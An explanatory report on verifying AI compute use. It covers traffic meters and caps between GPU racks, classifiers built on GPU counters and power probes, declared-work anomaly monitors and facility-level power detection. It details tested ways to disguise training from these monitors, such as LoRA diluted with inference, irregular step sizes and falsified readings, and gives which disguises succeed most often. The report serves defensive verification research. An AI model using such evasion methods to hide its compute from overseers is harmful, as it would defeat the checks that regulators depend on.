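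Drawing the boundary around the whole rack solves much of this problem. *Vera Rubin scales up the rack*, a post by the networking software company Hedgehog, describes inference tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production rack of NVIDIA's next generation. The tests spread one model over many GPUs and separated reading the prompt from writing the response, as DeepSeek did, but no network connected the rack to any other, so all the heavy traffic stayed inside it. With such hardware, an operator could accept a tight limit on traffic between racks and still serve a large model efficiently.

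But more training can also be hidden inside a larger boundary. Cankaya notes that Google's pods can link more than 9,000 accelerators before any traffic has to leave the pod, enough for an entire frontier training run. If each of 9,000 accelerators matched an H100 and ran at 40 per cent utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about a month without sending any gradients across the boundary. NVIDIA's racks are growing too, and Cankaya mentions a coming version with 576 GPUs. Any rule about where to put the meter will need revision as hardware changes, and one rule may not suit every manufacturer.

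The traffic count also depends on what else uses the metered link. Some datacentres keep separate networks for accelerators, storage and ordinary communication, while others run them through shared switches. On a shared link, the count includes training data, saved models and any other traffic between chips and disks.

### Heavy traffic without training

Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test scientific simulations, and they name weather models as one gap. Simulations would probably set off the alarms. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and gives each node a block of them. After every time step, neighbouring nodes have to exchange the values along their shared faces. A block of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, with ten 8-byte values per cell, has about 480 megabytes of data on its six faces. At one step per second, the node would send 480 times the proposed limit.

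This traffic goes both ways and repeats at regular intervals, much like gradient synchronisation, so neither volume nor direction would reliably distinguish the two. How often this problem occurs depends on who uses the accelerators. An inspector may never see a weather model in a datacentre that only serves chatbots, but such models could be one of the main sources of false alarms in a national laboratory.

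Some of AI companies' own work is also hard to classify as training or inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that a significant share of chip time goes to experiments, which may resemble neither production training nor production inference. They also leave open the case of reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating attempts. A traffic meter could miss a training run with low traffic or flag an innocent experiment.

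### Loading a model and synchronising one

The brief traffic spike when a model loads can look like a training synchronisation. A model's gradients are the same size as its weights when both use the same number format, so loading DeepSeek-R1 onto a node at 2 bytes per weight moves 1.342 terabytes, as much as the node receives in one synchronisation. Ordinary training synchronises every few seconds, which is easy to distinguish from a model that loads once a week. Low-communication training synchronises much less often, which makes the two harder to distinguish.

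Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest three remedies: judging the total over a longer period, allowing infrequent bursts, or loading models through a server the verifier trusts, which first checks the weights. Allowing infrequent bursts conflicts with their detection of DiLoCo, which depended on noticing such bursts. The trusted server avoids this conflict because it exempts only transfers the verifier has examined. But it requires more than a meter, because the verifier or its equipment has to handle the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also note that loading goes in one direction, which would help the verifier tell it from synchronisation.

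### A meter or a hard cap

A hard cap depends less on careful measurement than a meter does, because it holds traffic below the limit at all times, regardless of the sampling interval. The experimental meter took a reading every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the hourly total the more reliable alarm.

The effect of a bandwidth cap on training depends on its level and on how often the chips need to synchronise. In the experiment, the ordinary run moved over 10 terabytes at roughly 2 GB/s, which takes about an hour and a half. At 1 MB/s, the same data would need 116 days, while the 100 gigabytes of the low-communication run would need only 28 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect reasonable limits to slow training by a prohibitive factor, for example a hundred. Based on their figures, the factor appears to be nearer twenty for a small model that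 synchronises rarely.

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, has built a prototype bandwidth cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it uses a data processing unit, a programmable network card, to limit the bandwidth of a tray, one of the flat servers that slide into a rack. They regard its success as support for the approach, but they don't give its limit or any results with AI workloads. The prototype shows that ordinary networking hardware can enforce a cap, but it doesn't settle where the cap should go. In an NVL72 rack, each tray holds four GPUs, and the trays also exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. Capping every network card would therefore limit traffic into and out of the rack but not the NVLink traffic between its trays. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a more intrusive pilot, on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, that copies network traffic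 and reruns some of the work to check it.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dividing a datacentre into rack-sized pods of 72 GPUs and limiting each pod to 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction. This is 125 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit, and more than four times the 27 MB/s that follows from Cankaya's figures. Lucid would also send requests to pods at random, so that an operator couldn't easily use them to pass data between chosen pods. The start-up estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's frontier models would take at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long. Nobody has built or attacked the design yet, and Lucid states that an AI research tool generated the analysis behind the estimate.

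The estimate applies to models too large for a single pod. Training needs several times as much memory as inference, so the parts of such a model would have to communicate constantly over the capped links. Smaller models can be trained within a pod. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, the 671-billion-weight model needs about 10.7 terabytes for training, which would fit in the 13.5 terabytes of fast memory that Lucid assumes for a pod. Pods training it together would have to exchange gradients, and each exchange takes about three hours at 125 MB/s. Exchanging them after every 10-second step would slow training down a thousandfold. With one exchange every 500 steps, the delay averages about 21 seconds per step, and training takes roughly three times as long. At 1 MB/s, the same run would take about 270 times as long.

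These figures leave out any loss in model quality, but they show that the level of the cap matters a great deal. A cap high enough to allow every commercial service may only delay low-communication training of a model that fits inside one pod. Lucid acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models smaller than the current frontier and for entirely new training methods. It would leave fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod to a later system that reruns part of the work.

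The cap would also change how companies run their services. Lucid would turn each pod into a machine that only runs inference. If a model needed to search the web or run a program, software outside the pod would do it and return the result as a new request. Lucid calls this the most burdensome requirement for developers. Debugging inside a pod would become much harder, and so would research with custom software. A meter would require none of these changes, but it would produce more alarms to investigate.

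### The weaknesses its designers list

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list nine disadvantages of interconnect limits. They have answers to some of them.

| Weakness | Their reply |
|---|---|
| The operator controls the monitor and can falsify its readings | The method needs more secure versions, and this one isn't fit for production |
| The traffic gap applies mainly to pre-training that updates all the weights | Limits may fail against reinforcement learning and low-rank adaptation, which need further study |
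| Better low-communication training may fit under the limit | Current methods still differ from inference |
| Traffic can't show which model a node is serving | None, though other methods can work alongside the limit |
| Data may travel over channels outside the limiter's reach | None, and some channels may be hard to detect |
| Small training runs can stay inside one group of chips | None, the limits would not prevent them |
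| Each network layout needs its own installation | The adjustments are small |
| Loading a model exceeds the limit | Longer averages, exceptions or a trusted loading server |
| An operator can train for longer | Reasonable limits would make the delay prohibitive |

Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so the volume of gradient data shrinks in proportion. If the added weights amount to 1 per cent of the 671-billion-weight model, the calculated traffic falls from about 260 GB/s to 2.7 GB/s, still about a hundred times the 27 MB/s of a commercial inference service. If they amount to 0.01 per cent, it falls to 27 MB/s, the same as the inference service. How much this matters depends on what developers can achieve by training so few weights, which traffic measurements can't show.

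Sarbakysh and Moskvin want to prioritise repeating the experiment on more representative hardware, with faster links inside and between the nodes. They expect similar results, and then want others to attack the system and look for production workloads in which training and inference look most alike. Lucid Computing has planned an 18-month trial that would cover part of this work. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with a total of 16 H100s, a traffic limiter and live workloads at a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and one target is to detect traffic above an approved threshold. The parties have committed to publishing the results even if the system fails. Lucid cautions that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster, and that nobody has worked out how to scale from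 two servers to 100,000 accelerators.

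## Laboratory tests that classify a GPU's work from counters and power draw

A traffic meter doesn't detect training that stays inside one group of chips, and an operation count can be the same for a training run and a busy chatbot. But training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, which readings taken every second or faster can detect. In 2026, researchers tested three ways of recognising training from such readings on real GPUs, and they deliberately disguised some of the training.

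### From totals to readings over time

A chip that draws a steady 600 watts uses as much energy in a day as one that alternates between 700 watts for 0.8 seconds and 200 watts for 0.2 seconds. Telling them apart requires frequent power readings.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether arithmetic intensity alone was enough to identify training. This is the total number of operations a chip performs divided by the total bytes it moves to or from memory. On an H100, 101 of 286 configurations of non-training work (35 per cent) fell within the range for training. Reading a prompt was one of the hardest cases to distinguish from training, because the model processes many tokens at once in both. They chose the configurations to be difficult, so 35 per cent is not a false-alarm rate for ordinary work, but the result does show that a fixed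 cut-off on this ratio would be unreliable.

Their own method uses nine counters that NVIDIA GPUs already report. They measure core activity, memory activity, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip. The counters contain no code, training data or weights, but they reveal more than a daily total does. For example, an observer can infer the model's maximum size from the amount of memory in use.

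More frequent power readings could reveal even more. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have recovered the architecture and even the weights of neural networks from the physical emissions of chips. How much a power trace reveals about a workload's content therefore depends partly on what the verifier does with it.

Reading more detailed counters can slow a job greatly. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a GPU's low-level performance counters to oversee AI models without inspecting them directly. According to Rahman and Tajdari, the system reads 24 counters for each small program the GPU runs and identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. They report that it also adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. They attribute the slowdown to the profiler that collects the readings, a debugging tool not designed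 for continuous use. The accuracy figures aren't comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's own, because Xu and colleagues were distinguishing kinds of inference from each other rather than looking for training.

### Nine counters, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent datacentre GPU. Training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 that were disguised, and inference for 352. The other 185 covered scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The recordings total about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five minutes per run.

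They cut each recording into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw, its spread, and how closely a signal repeats after a delay. They then classified the windows with a random forest, a set of decision trees (here 400) that each apply a series of tests to the statistics to pick a class. The most common pick becomes the result. A simpler method that gives each statistic a fixed weight reached only 90 per cent accuracy, which suggests that combinations of signals matter.

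For testing, they kept all the windows of a run together, so the forest never learned from one part of a run and then classified another. The forest was 98.2 per cent accurate. It detected 98.9 per cent of training and raised false alarms on 3.06 per cent of other work. Because that false-alarm rate applies to each half-minute window, the alarms would add up quickly across a large fleet. Five-second windows were almost as accurate, at 98.15 per cent.

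The classifier also worked on GPU models that were not in its training data. When it was trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, accuracy was 100 per cent in eight of the nine tests and above 99 per cent in the test on the B200. This is encouraging for a regulator who can't collect examples from every new chip. But the eight GPU models used for training had run many of the same programs as the ninth, so the test is better evidence that the classifier can handle unfamiliar chips than that it can handle unfamiliar work. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often did worse than a coin toss on datacentre GPUs.

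They then spent five rounds trying to defeat their own classifier. In each round they designed new ways to disguise training, tested them, and retrained the classifier on the results. To measure how it would handle a disguise nobody had anticipated, they trained it on ordinary work and other disguises, but not the one under test.

| Round | Class of disguise | Detected by the previous classifier | Detected after retraining, with this disguise withheld |
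|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altering how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods, one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Combined methods, several GPUs | 71–100% | At least 99.6% |
| 5 | Attacks designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

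New disguises often worked well at first. Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it detected every later case of it. Its average detection rate for disguises it hadn't seen was 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent with the fifth round included. (Gargiulo and Kulp cite the second average as 98.2 per cent, which is the accuracy over the whole collection of runs.)

Both averages weight the 20 families of disguises equally, but an operator trying to avoid detection would choose the best disguise available. Five families had detection rates below 90 per cent. The lowest rate, 43 per cent, was for a family that combined low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights, with a large amount of inference. The designers of those disguises knew how the previous classifier worked.

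Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. Security engineers often assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, so this round may be a fairer test than that description suggests. Windows from the same training run resemble each other, so a disguise that works once may work all day, even though a long run gives the classifier many chances to detect it. Each extra window also adds another chance of a false alarm.

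Detection was close to perfect in the tests with several GPUs, which are the most relevant to frontier training. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the distinctive traffic between GPUs during training. None of their nine counters measures the NVLink connections that carry this traffic, so the classifier must have relied on its indirect effects, such as changes in power draw or in how busy the chips were.

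The researchers also checked the GPU's reported power against a meter at the wall socket of a desktop computer. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts. During four families of disguised training, it drew 180 to 230 watts because the disguises kept the main processor busy. A second meter outside the chip could therefore expose some disguises that the chip's counters miss. It would also help address the more basic risk that the operator's own software, which reports the counters, could falsify them.

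### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, so their measurements didn't rely on the operator's software. The probe took about 10 million readings a second in five-second recordings. It responds only to changes in the current, so it can't measure the total energy the chip uses.

The recordings covered 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference, full training, LoRA, and training that combines several small batches before each weight update. Including 25 workloads unrelated to AI, there were 930 ordinary recordings. A random forest sorted recordings of models left out of its training data into training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy. Slower measuring equipment may be enough, because almost all the useful signal lay at low frequencies, and accuracy was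 still 95 per cent at about 38,000 readings a second.

Another 680 recordings contained training disguised in one of four ways. After being trained on three of the disguises, the classifier detected the fourth at least 99 per cent of the time, with one exception. This was again LoRA diluted with inference, which it detected between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Weight updates took up only about 1 per cent of those diluted LoRA recordings, too little to change statistics calculated over the full five seconds.

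Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that searches for the brief drop in power during a single weight update. This raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98 per cent. They set the rule's threshold so that it raised no new false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but when they set the threshold on some of the recordings and tested the rule on the rest, it did raise some. They wrote the rule after studying this disguise, so the 98 per cent doesn't show how it would perform against an operator who knew about the rule.

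In the four models with reported slowdowns, the disguises made training 28 to 69 per cent slower than ordinary full training, so it took 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. If the same slowdowns applied to the 54-day Llama run, it would have taken between 75 and 176 days. A developer with enough chips could avoid the delay by using more of them, but would then have more hardware to hide.

The inference in these recordings consisted only of reading prompts. That made the comparison with training harder in one way, since the two resemble each other, but it also left out text generation, which occupies much of a chatbot's time.

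Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the classifier on new recordings from an H200. He fitted one version to Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings and another to all their recordings, including the disguised ones. The version fitted to all the recordings labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of those windows but completely missed one disguised training run. The comparison isn't exact, because Kimpson's equipment took slower readings and his copy of the classifier reached only 91 per cent accuracy on the original recordings. Still, the verifier could not have predicted which of the two errors to expect.

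### Recording the permitted work instead

In Kimpson's own method, the operator declares what a GPU will run, and the verifier records that work in advance. A statistical model learns what the recordings look like and flags anything that differs enough from them, so the method doesn't need examples of training. Scher and Thiergart of MIRI had proposed this approach, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried it with sensors outside the chip.

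He recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200, which ran a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. He used one set of recordings to fit the statistical model of normal activity, and a second set to determine how unusual a five-second window had to be before the monitor flagged it. An alarm began when the monitor flagged three of five consecutive windows.

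On the test day, Kimpson alternated training with declared inference in 188 complete episodes lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of them began, and he counted these as detected after checking that the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes. In separate recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows in every other class of disguise he tried. Those classes didn't include diluted LoRA, and he didn't adapt any disguise to the monitor.

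The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. It generated text for only 28 minutes and spent no time processing prompts. The monitor raised no alarm during text generation, but with so little data, the true rate could be as high as about six an hour. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how many false alarms a busy server would cause.

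In this design, an alarm shows that the GPU did something undeclared, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm almost all the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged a run that performed training steps but discarded every update, so the model never changed. An inspector would have to ask the operator to explain each case.

#### When the reference recording is wrong

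The method depends on a reference made up of recordings of permitted work. If the recordings leave out a kind of declared work, the monitor flags that work as suspicious. When Kimpson tested a reference that contained no idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU was idle. He calls this a loud failure, because the verifier can tell that something is wrong and correct the reference.

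Silent failures are more dangerous. If the recordings used to set the alarm threshold contain work that the statistical model never learned, the threshold rises, and hidden training can stay below it. One monitor with this fault missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so its record looked slightly cleaner than the working monitor's. Training in the reference recordings can have the same effect, because the model learns it as normal. The operator controls what the chip does during these recordings, so inspectors would need to supervise them.

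Inspectors can expose some silent failures by running a known training job. The working monitor flagged every window of such a job, while the monitor that had missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17 per cent of windows. In another test, however, a faulty monitor flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training but missed a disguised run completely. The known job therefore has to resemble the disguised training that concerns inspectors, so they still need examples of training, though only to check the monitor.

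References also go out of date. Kimpson built one from about four minutes of text generation on one day, and it flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11 per cent in the rest of the original recording. Recording over several days helps, but a company that serves dozens of models and often changes its software would need many more recordings than he made. He did not test how the effort grows.

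| | Chip counters with labelled examples | Current probe with labelled examples | Current probe with declared work only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | Nine counters, once a second | About 10 million a second | About 200,000 a second |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 | One H200 |
| What an alarm means | Probably training | Probably training | Not the declared work |
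| Ordinary work | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 97% accuracy | One alarm in 8.8 hours, mostly idle |
| Unfamiliar disguises | 95.2% on average, or 92.2% with informed attacks; 43% at worst | At least 99% for three classes; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule | At least 99.9% of windows; diluted LoRA not tested |
| Main weakness | The operator's machine reports the readings | Unfamiliar permitted work can look like training | The reference may be incomplete or corrupt |

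The percentages in the table come from different recordings and disguises, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Kimpson did compare two designs on the same data, by training a classifier with labelled examples from the GPU it would monitor. That classifier also found all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of text generation. The main advantage of modelling only declared work is that the verifier doesn't have to anticipate how an operator might disguise training, but the operator has to declare everything the chips do.

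### Can an operator hide the energy of the backward pass?

Rahman and Tajdari believe that physics ultimately gives the verifier an advantage. They argue that, because of the backward pass, training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, and about three times as many operations. In their view, an operator can move this consumption around or train less, but can't eliminate it while still changing the weights. If the argument holds, power readings would remain useful against disguises nobody has thought of yet.

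The argument depends on the number of tokens, which neither a power meter nor an operation counter can measure. LoRA training also takes only about twice as many operations per token as inference, rather than three times as many. The chip still has to carry the error back through the whole model, but it computes gradients only for the added weights, which reduces the work from about 6 operations per weight per token to about 4.

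Converting energy into operations causes a further difficulty. The energy a chip uses over a period is

energy = operations × energy per operation + overhead,

where the overhead includes the power that the chip draws when idle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100s. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold across their tests. Most of that variation came from the number format, and a factor of nearly two came from the numbers being multiplied. Clock speed also matters, although they couldn't control it in their experiments. The operator chooses all three, and a power meter shows none of them.

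Researchers estimated how much hidden computing a power meter could miss if the operator declared other work and the verifier could confirm that work's number format. They measured the hidden computing as a share of the operations the machine could have performed in the declared format over the same period. They hid a share of 0.41 in experiments and calculated an upper limit of 1.16. The limit can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work. The true maximum lies between these two figures, so a power total alone provides only a weak limit on hidden computing.

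These figures allow for hidden arithmetic of the kind that uses the least energy per operation, some of which would be useless for training. If the hidden work has to use 16-bit numbers, as frontier training probably would, the upper limit falls from 1.16 to 0.66. Without that restriction, the limit falls to 0.059 if the verifier can repeat the declared work at a known clock speed, the hidden work uses at least as much energy per operation as the language-model layers that Kimpson and colleagues tested, and the chip stays active throughout. No method of checking the clock speed is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues also took their readings from the chip's own energy counter, and haven't extended the calculation to a facility with many chips.

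All three classifier designs recognise training mainly by how the chip's activity changes, so their success is not evidence that energy can't be hidden. An operator can alter that pattern without reducing the energy that training needs. Rahman and Tajdari propose a two-stage version for practical use, which first identifies AI work and then separates training from inference. The second stage ignores absolute power levels and relies on the pattern over time. The electrical-current probes don't measure steady current, and the statistics taken from them don't depend on signal strength.

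A weaker version of the argument still holds. Real training needs a backward pass, and disguising it usually means adding other work or waiting, both of which take time. The losses of 28 to 69 per cent that Gargiulo and Kulp reported are evidence of this, but they don't set a minimum, since a better disguise might cause smaller losses.

### From eight GPUs to a frontier cluster

None of these experiments used more than eight GPUs at once, whereas the Llama run used 16,000. Kimpson used one GPU, as did Gargiulo and Kulp. A single GPU doesn't synchronise gradients with others, so its recordings lack the communication pauses that occur in large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari recorded communication between GPUs, but only within one node. They expect training across several nodes to remain distinctive, but they haven't tested this.

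The models were small as well. Rahman and Tajdari trained models of up to 70 billion weights, and the largest models in the two probe studies had 21 billion and 168 million. Larger models can change the timing of the signal. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed that a training step for a model with 671 billion weights takes about 10 seconds. At that pace, at least half of all five-second windows would contain no complete weight update. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training recording contained a complete update, and Kimpson excluded windows without a complete step from his detection rates. For such a model, a verifier would have to use longer windows or combine the results of many short ones.

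Gargiulo and Kulp ran each workload in a continuous loop, which gives a cleaner signal than a real datacentre would. A commercial service handles prompts of different lengths from many users, and demand rises and falls through the day. Rahman and Tajdari list this kind of service among the gaps in their tests. None of the three studies reports results for reinforcement learning, which alternates between generating outputs and training on them. An honest developer's reinforcement learning could therefore look much like training hidden among inference.

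Large training runs may also be easier for a verifier to detect, because the whole facility's power draw falls and rises when thousands of GPUs pause together to exchange gradients. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the training cycle on a single busy A100 changed its power draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. In published descriptions of large runs, power falls by about 30 per cent during communication. They simulated a facility based on these descriptions and looked for a regular cycle of roughly one second, using a method that could follow the cycle as it drifted. When the operator did not try to hide the training, they detected at least 96 per cent of it in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

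The meter had to take at least two readings a second. Detection fell to 33 per cent at one reading a second, although that rate was enough for the nine chip counters. The method detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so a batch of inference jobs that start and stop together could trigger a false alarm.

Of the eight classes of disguise in the simulation, only extreme irregularity in the amount of work per training step was effective. It hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows. Over a full day, Kimpson and colleagues still caught 87 per cent of the runs that used the most effective form, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent per run. In a test on a model with 30 million weights, training with that form took 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result, and training with another form took 267 per cent more. Nobody knows whether the increase would be similar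 for a frontier model.

The simulation of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues wrote the simulation of inference themselves and haven't compared it with power readings from a real service. If real inference is more rhythmic than they assumed, the false-alarm rate would rise. They plan to repeat the test with real training on many GPUs and a meter outside the machines, but don't yet have the hardware.

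## Records from working machines and the number of false alarms

In the laboratory tests, researchers chose, started and labelled the jobs. A regulator would use the same classifiers on machines where thousands of people run their own jobs and hardly anyone records what a job was for. Records from working machines give some idea of how much ordinary work looks like training, and so of how many alarms would be false.

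### Plenty of readings, few labels

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released monitoring records from a cluster with 448 NVIDIA V100s, an older datacentre GPU. The records total more than 2 terabytes, but only about 2 gigabytes have labels. The researchers obtained those labels by running 3,430 jobs themselves, so the labelled data is closer to an experiment on a working machine than to a sample of what its users did.

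For each GPU, the challenge supplies one minute of seven readings, including power draw, memory in use and how busy the GPU was, taken about nine times a second. The task is to identify which of 26 neural networks the GPU was training. The best classifier, a random forest, was right 93 per cent of the time on a minute from the middle of a job, but the same method was right only 82 per cent of the time on the first minute. Tang and colleagues suspect that jobs look alike while they load and prepare data. With another classifier, the variance of GPU activity and the variance of power draw were among the three most informative statistics. This agrees with the laboratory finding that changes over time are more informative than average levels.

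Every labelled job was training, so the 93 per cent does not measure how well the classifier can tell training from other work, such as running a chatbot or a simulation. The figure may also be too high. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced about 18,000 GPU recordings, and recordings from one job resemble each other. The paper doesn't say whether recordings from the same job were kept together when the data was divided into training and test sets.

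### A month of scientific computing

Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, has 7,168 NVIDIA A100s. Cankur, Austin and colleagues, in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, analysed 75,703 jobs that real users ran on it in March 2025. The study shows the mix of jobs a monitor would have to sort through, but it can't be used to calculate error rates because nobody labelled the jobs as training or anything else.

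The most useful reading for that purpose, which the laboratory classifier lacked, shows which of a GPU's arithmetic circuits are active. Perlmutter's counters record this, and each circuit handles particular number formats. Physical simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while large training runs mostly use 16-bit or shorter ones. In 44 per cent of the jobs, only the 64-bit circuits showed significant activity, so a verifier could set these jobs aside with little risk of missing a large language model. Another 28 per cent used tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices and do most of the computation in training. But nearly two-thirds of those jobs also used the 64-bit circuits, and an A100's tensor cores can themselves work with 64-bit numbers. Tensor core activity therefore narrows the search but is not enough to identify a job as AI.

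Size and duration narrow the set of candidate jobs much further. About 85 per cent of the jobs ran on a single node of four GPUs, for an average of about 55 minutes, and no job may run for longer than 48 hours. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If one job used the whole machine for 48 hours at 40 per cent utilisation, it would perform about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, a sixty-fifth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A user would have to keep restarting the job for more than four months to reach that threshold. On a machine like this, the operation count and the inventory rule out almost every job before a classifier is needed.

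The records can't confirm the contrast that the laboratory classifiers relied on, because Perlmutter takes readings only every 10 seconds. If a training step lasts about a second, about ten steps pass between readings, and the records don't show the training cycle. Earlier records from the same machine are consistent with this. Cankur's *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* compared machine-learning jobs with others among 345,154 jobs from August to December 2023. The machine-learning jobs kept their GPUs busy more steadily than the rest. They also dominated both the jobs whose GPUs were active 70 to 100 per cent of the time and those whose GPUs were active less than about 10 per cent of the time, so a simple cut-off on activity would miss many of them.

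Cankur identified machine-learning jobs by searching the command that started each job for 18 keywords. The list includes both "training" and "inference", so the comparison can't distinguish training from inference. He warns that the method misses some machine-learning jobs and includes some jobs that aren't machine learning. Both studies also left out jobs that a monitor would have to handle: jobs shorter than three minutes, jobs from staff accounts (often maintenance and testing) and jobs that barely used their GPUs.

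### Innocent work that resembles training

How closely a job resembles training depends on which total the observer has.

| Innocent work | Operation count | Traffic between nodes | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate or physics simulation | Can be high, often with 64-bit numbers | Closest match: heavy, regular and in both directions | Can rise and fall with each time step |
| Large serving fleet | Closest match: can pass any legal threshold | Low between racks, heavy if a model spans several servers | High, usually irregular |
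| Many small experiments | Can equal one large run | Heavy within each group of chips, little between groups | Each chip shows real training |

Simulations, such as the weather model described earlier, are the main problem for a traffic meter. It's unclear from the Perlmutter records whether the direction of traffic would help distinguish them from training. Cankur and colleagues found that the amounts of data jobs sent and received over NVLink matched almost perfectly, but they averaged over all the GPUs in a job. Whatever one GPU sends over NVLink, another in the same node receives, so the two averages would match even if all the data flowed one way. A verifier who wanted to use direction would have to compare individual GPUs or nodes.

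Simulations can also mislead an observer who uses energy to estimate operations, because a job can draw a lot of power while performing comparatively few operations. About 81 per cent of the Perlmutter jobs were limited by memory speed rather than arithmetic. These jobs tended to use more energy than those limited by arithmetic for the same number of GPU-hours.

A serving fleet causes most trouble for an operation counter. In the earlier example, a chatbot reached 10^26 operations in 116 days. The fleet's power draw usually helps to distinguish it from training, because users send requests at irregular times. In their study of datacentre power, Kimpson and colleagues name two exceptions that may produce a regular cycle: servers that only read prompts under constant load, and large batches of offline work such as testing a model on thousands of questions.

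Small experiments cause a different kind of false alarm, in which a classifier correctly labels each chip as training but the conclusion that there is a frontier run is wrong. Traffic is the best of the three totals for distinguishing many small experiments from a frontier run, since fifty independent experiments don't need to exchange gradients with each other. Power readings for a whole building are less helpful. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also detect permitted fine-tuning or small training runs, and that it can't measure how large a run is.

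In one set of tests, three classifiers given simulated power readings separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They did badly on five look-alike loads they weren't designed for, including a non-AI program with a similar cycle, inference requests that arrived in regular waves and an oscillating power controller. Every classifier labelled at least 97 per cent of the recordings of each of these loads as training.

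The result shows that a low false-alarm rate against one kind of inference does not predict the rate against other work. It does not measure how common the misclassified loads are. Kimpson and colleagues built some of them by slightly altering their simulation of training, so the classifiers were unlikely to distinguish those from training.

### The view from a building's power supply

A single meter on a building's power supply could replace thousands of separate sensors. Operators already know that large training runs are visible there. Kimpson and colleagues cite Patel and colleagues' *POLCA* (2023), on power management in AI cloud companies, and Ko and Zhu's 2025 study of power grids as evidence that engineers treat the swings in power as a problem to control. Ko and Zhu's model of a training run broadly matches public power traces and the experience of datacentre engineers, but they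 couldn't test it against exact figures because companies don't share measurements of whole facilities.

The facility detector that caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training was therefore run on simulated power data. In the simulation, one large job used 90 per cent of the AI hardware's peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The detector classified the large job as training or inference. A modest number of small experiments in the background hardly affected the result, but the simulation didn't include a facility with no large training run where such experiments used most of the power.

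Detection depends as much on the meter as on the classifier. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average the power over no more than about half a second. With a one-second average, detection fell to 32 per cent, because the average covers roughly a whole training step and removes the rise and fall in power. The building's electrical equipment can also smooth out these changes. When the simulated equipment strongly suppressed changes at about the pace of the training cycle, detection fell to between 45 and 63 per cent. A datacentre may install equipment to smooth its power draw just to protect the grid, and the verifier would then need a second meter closer to the chips.

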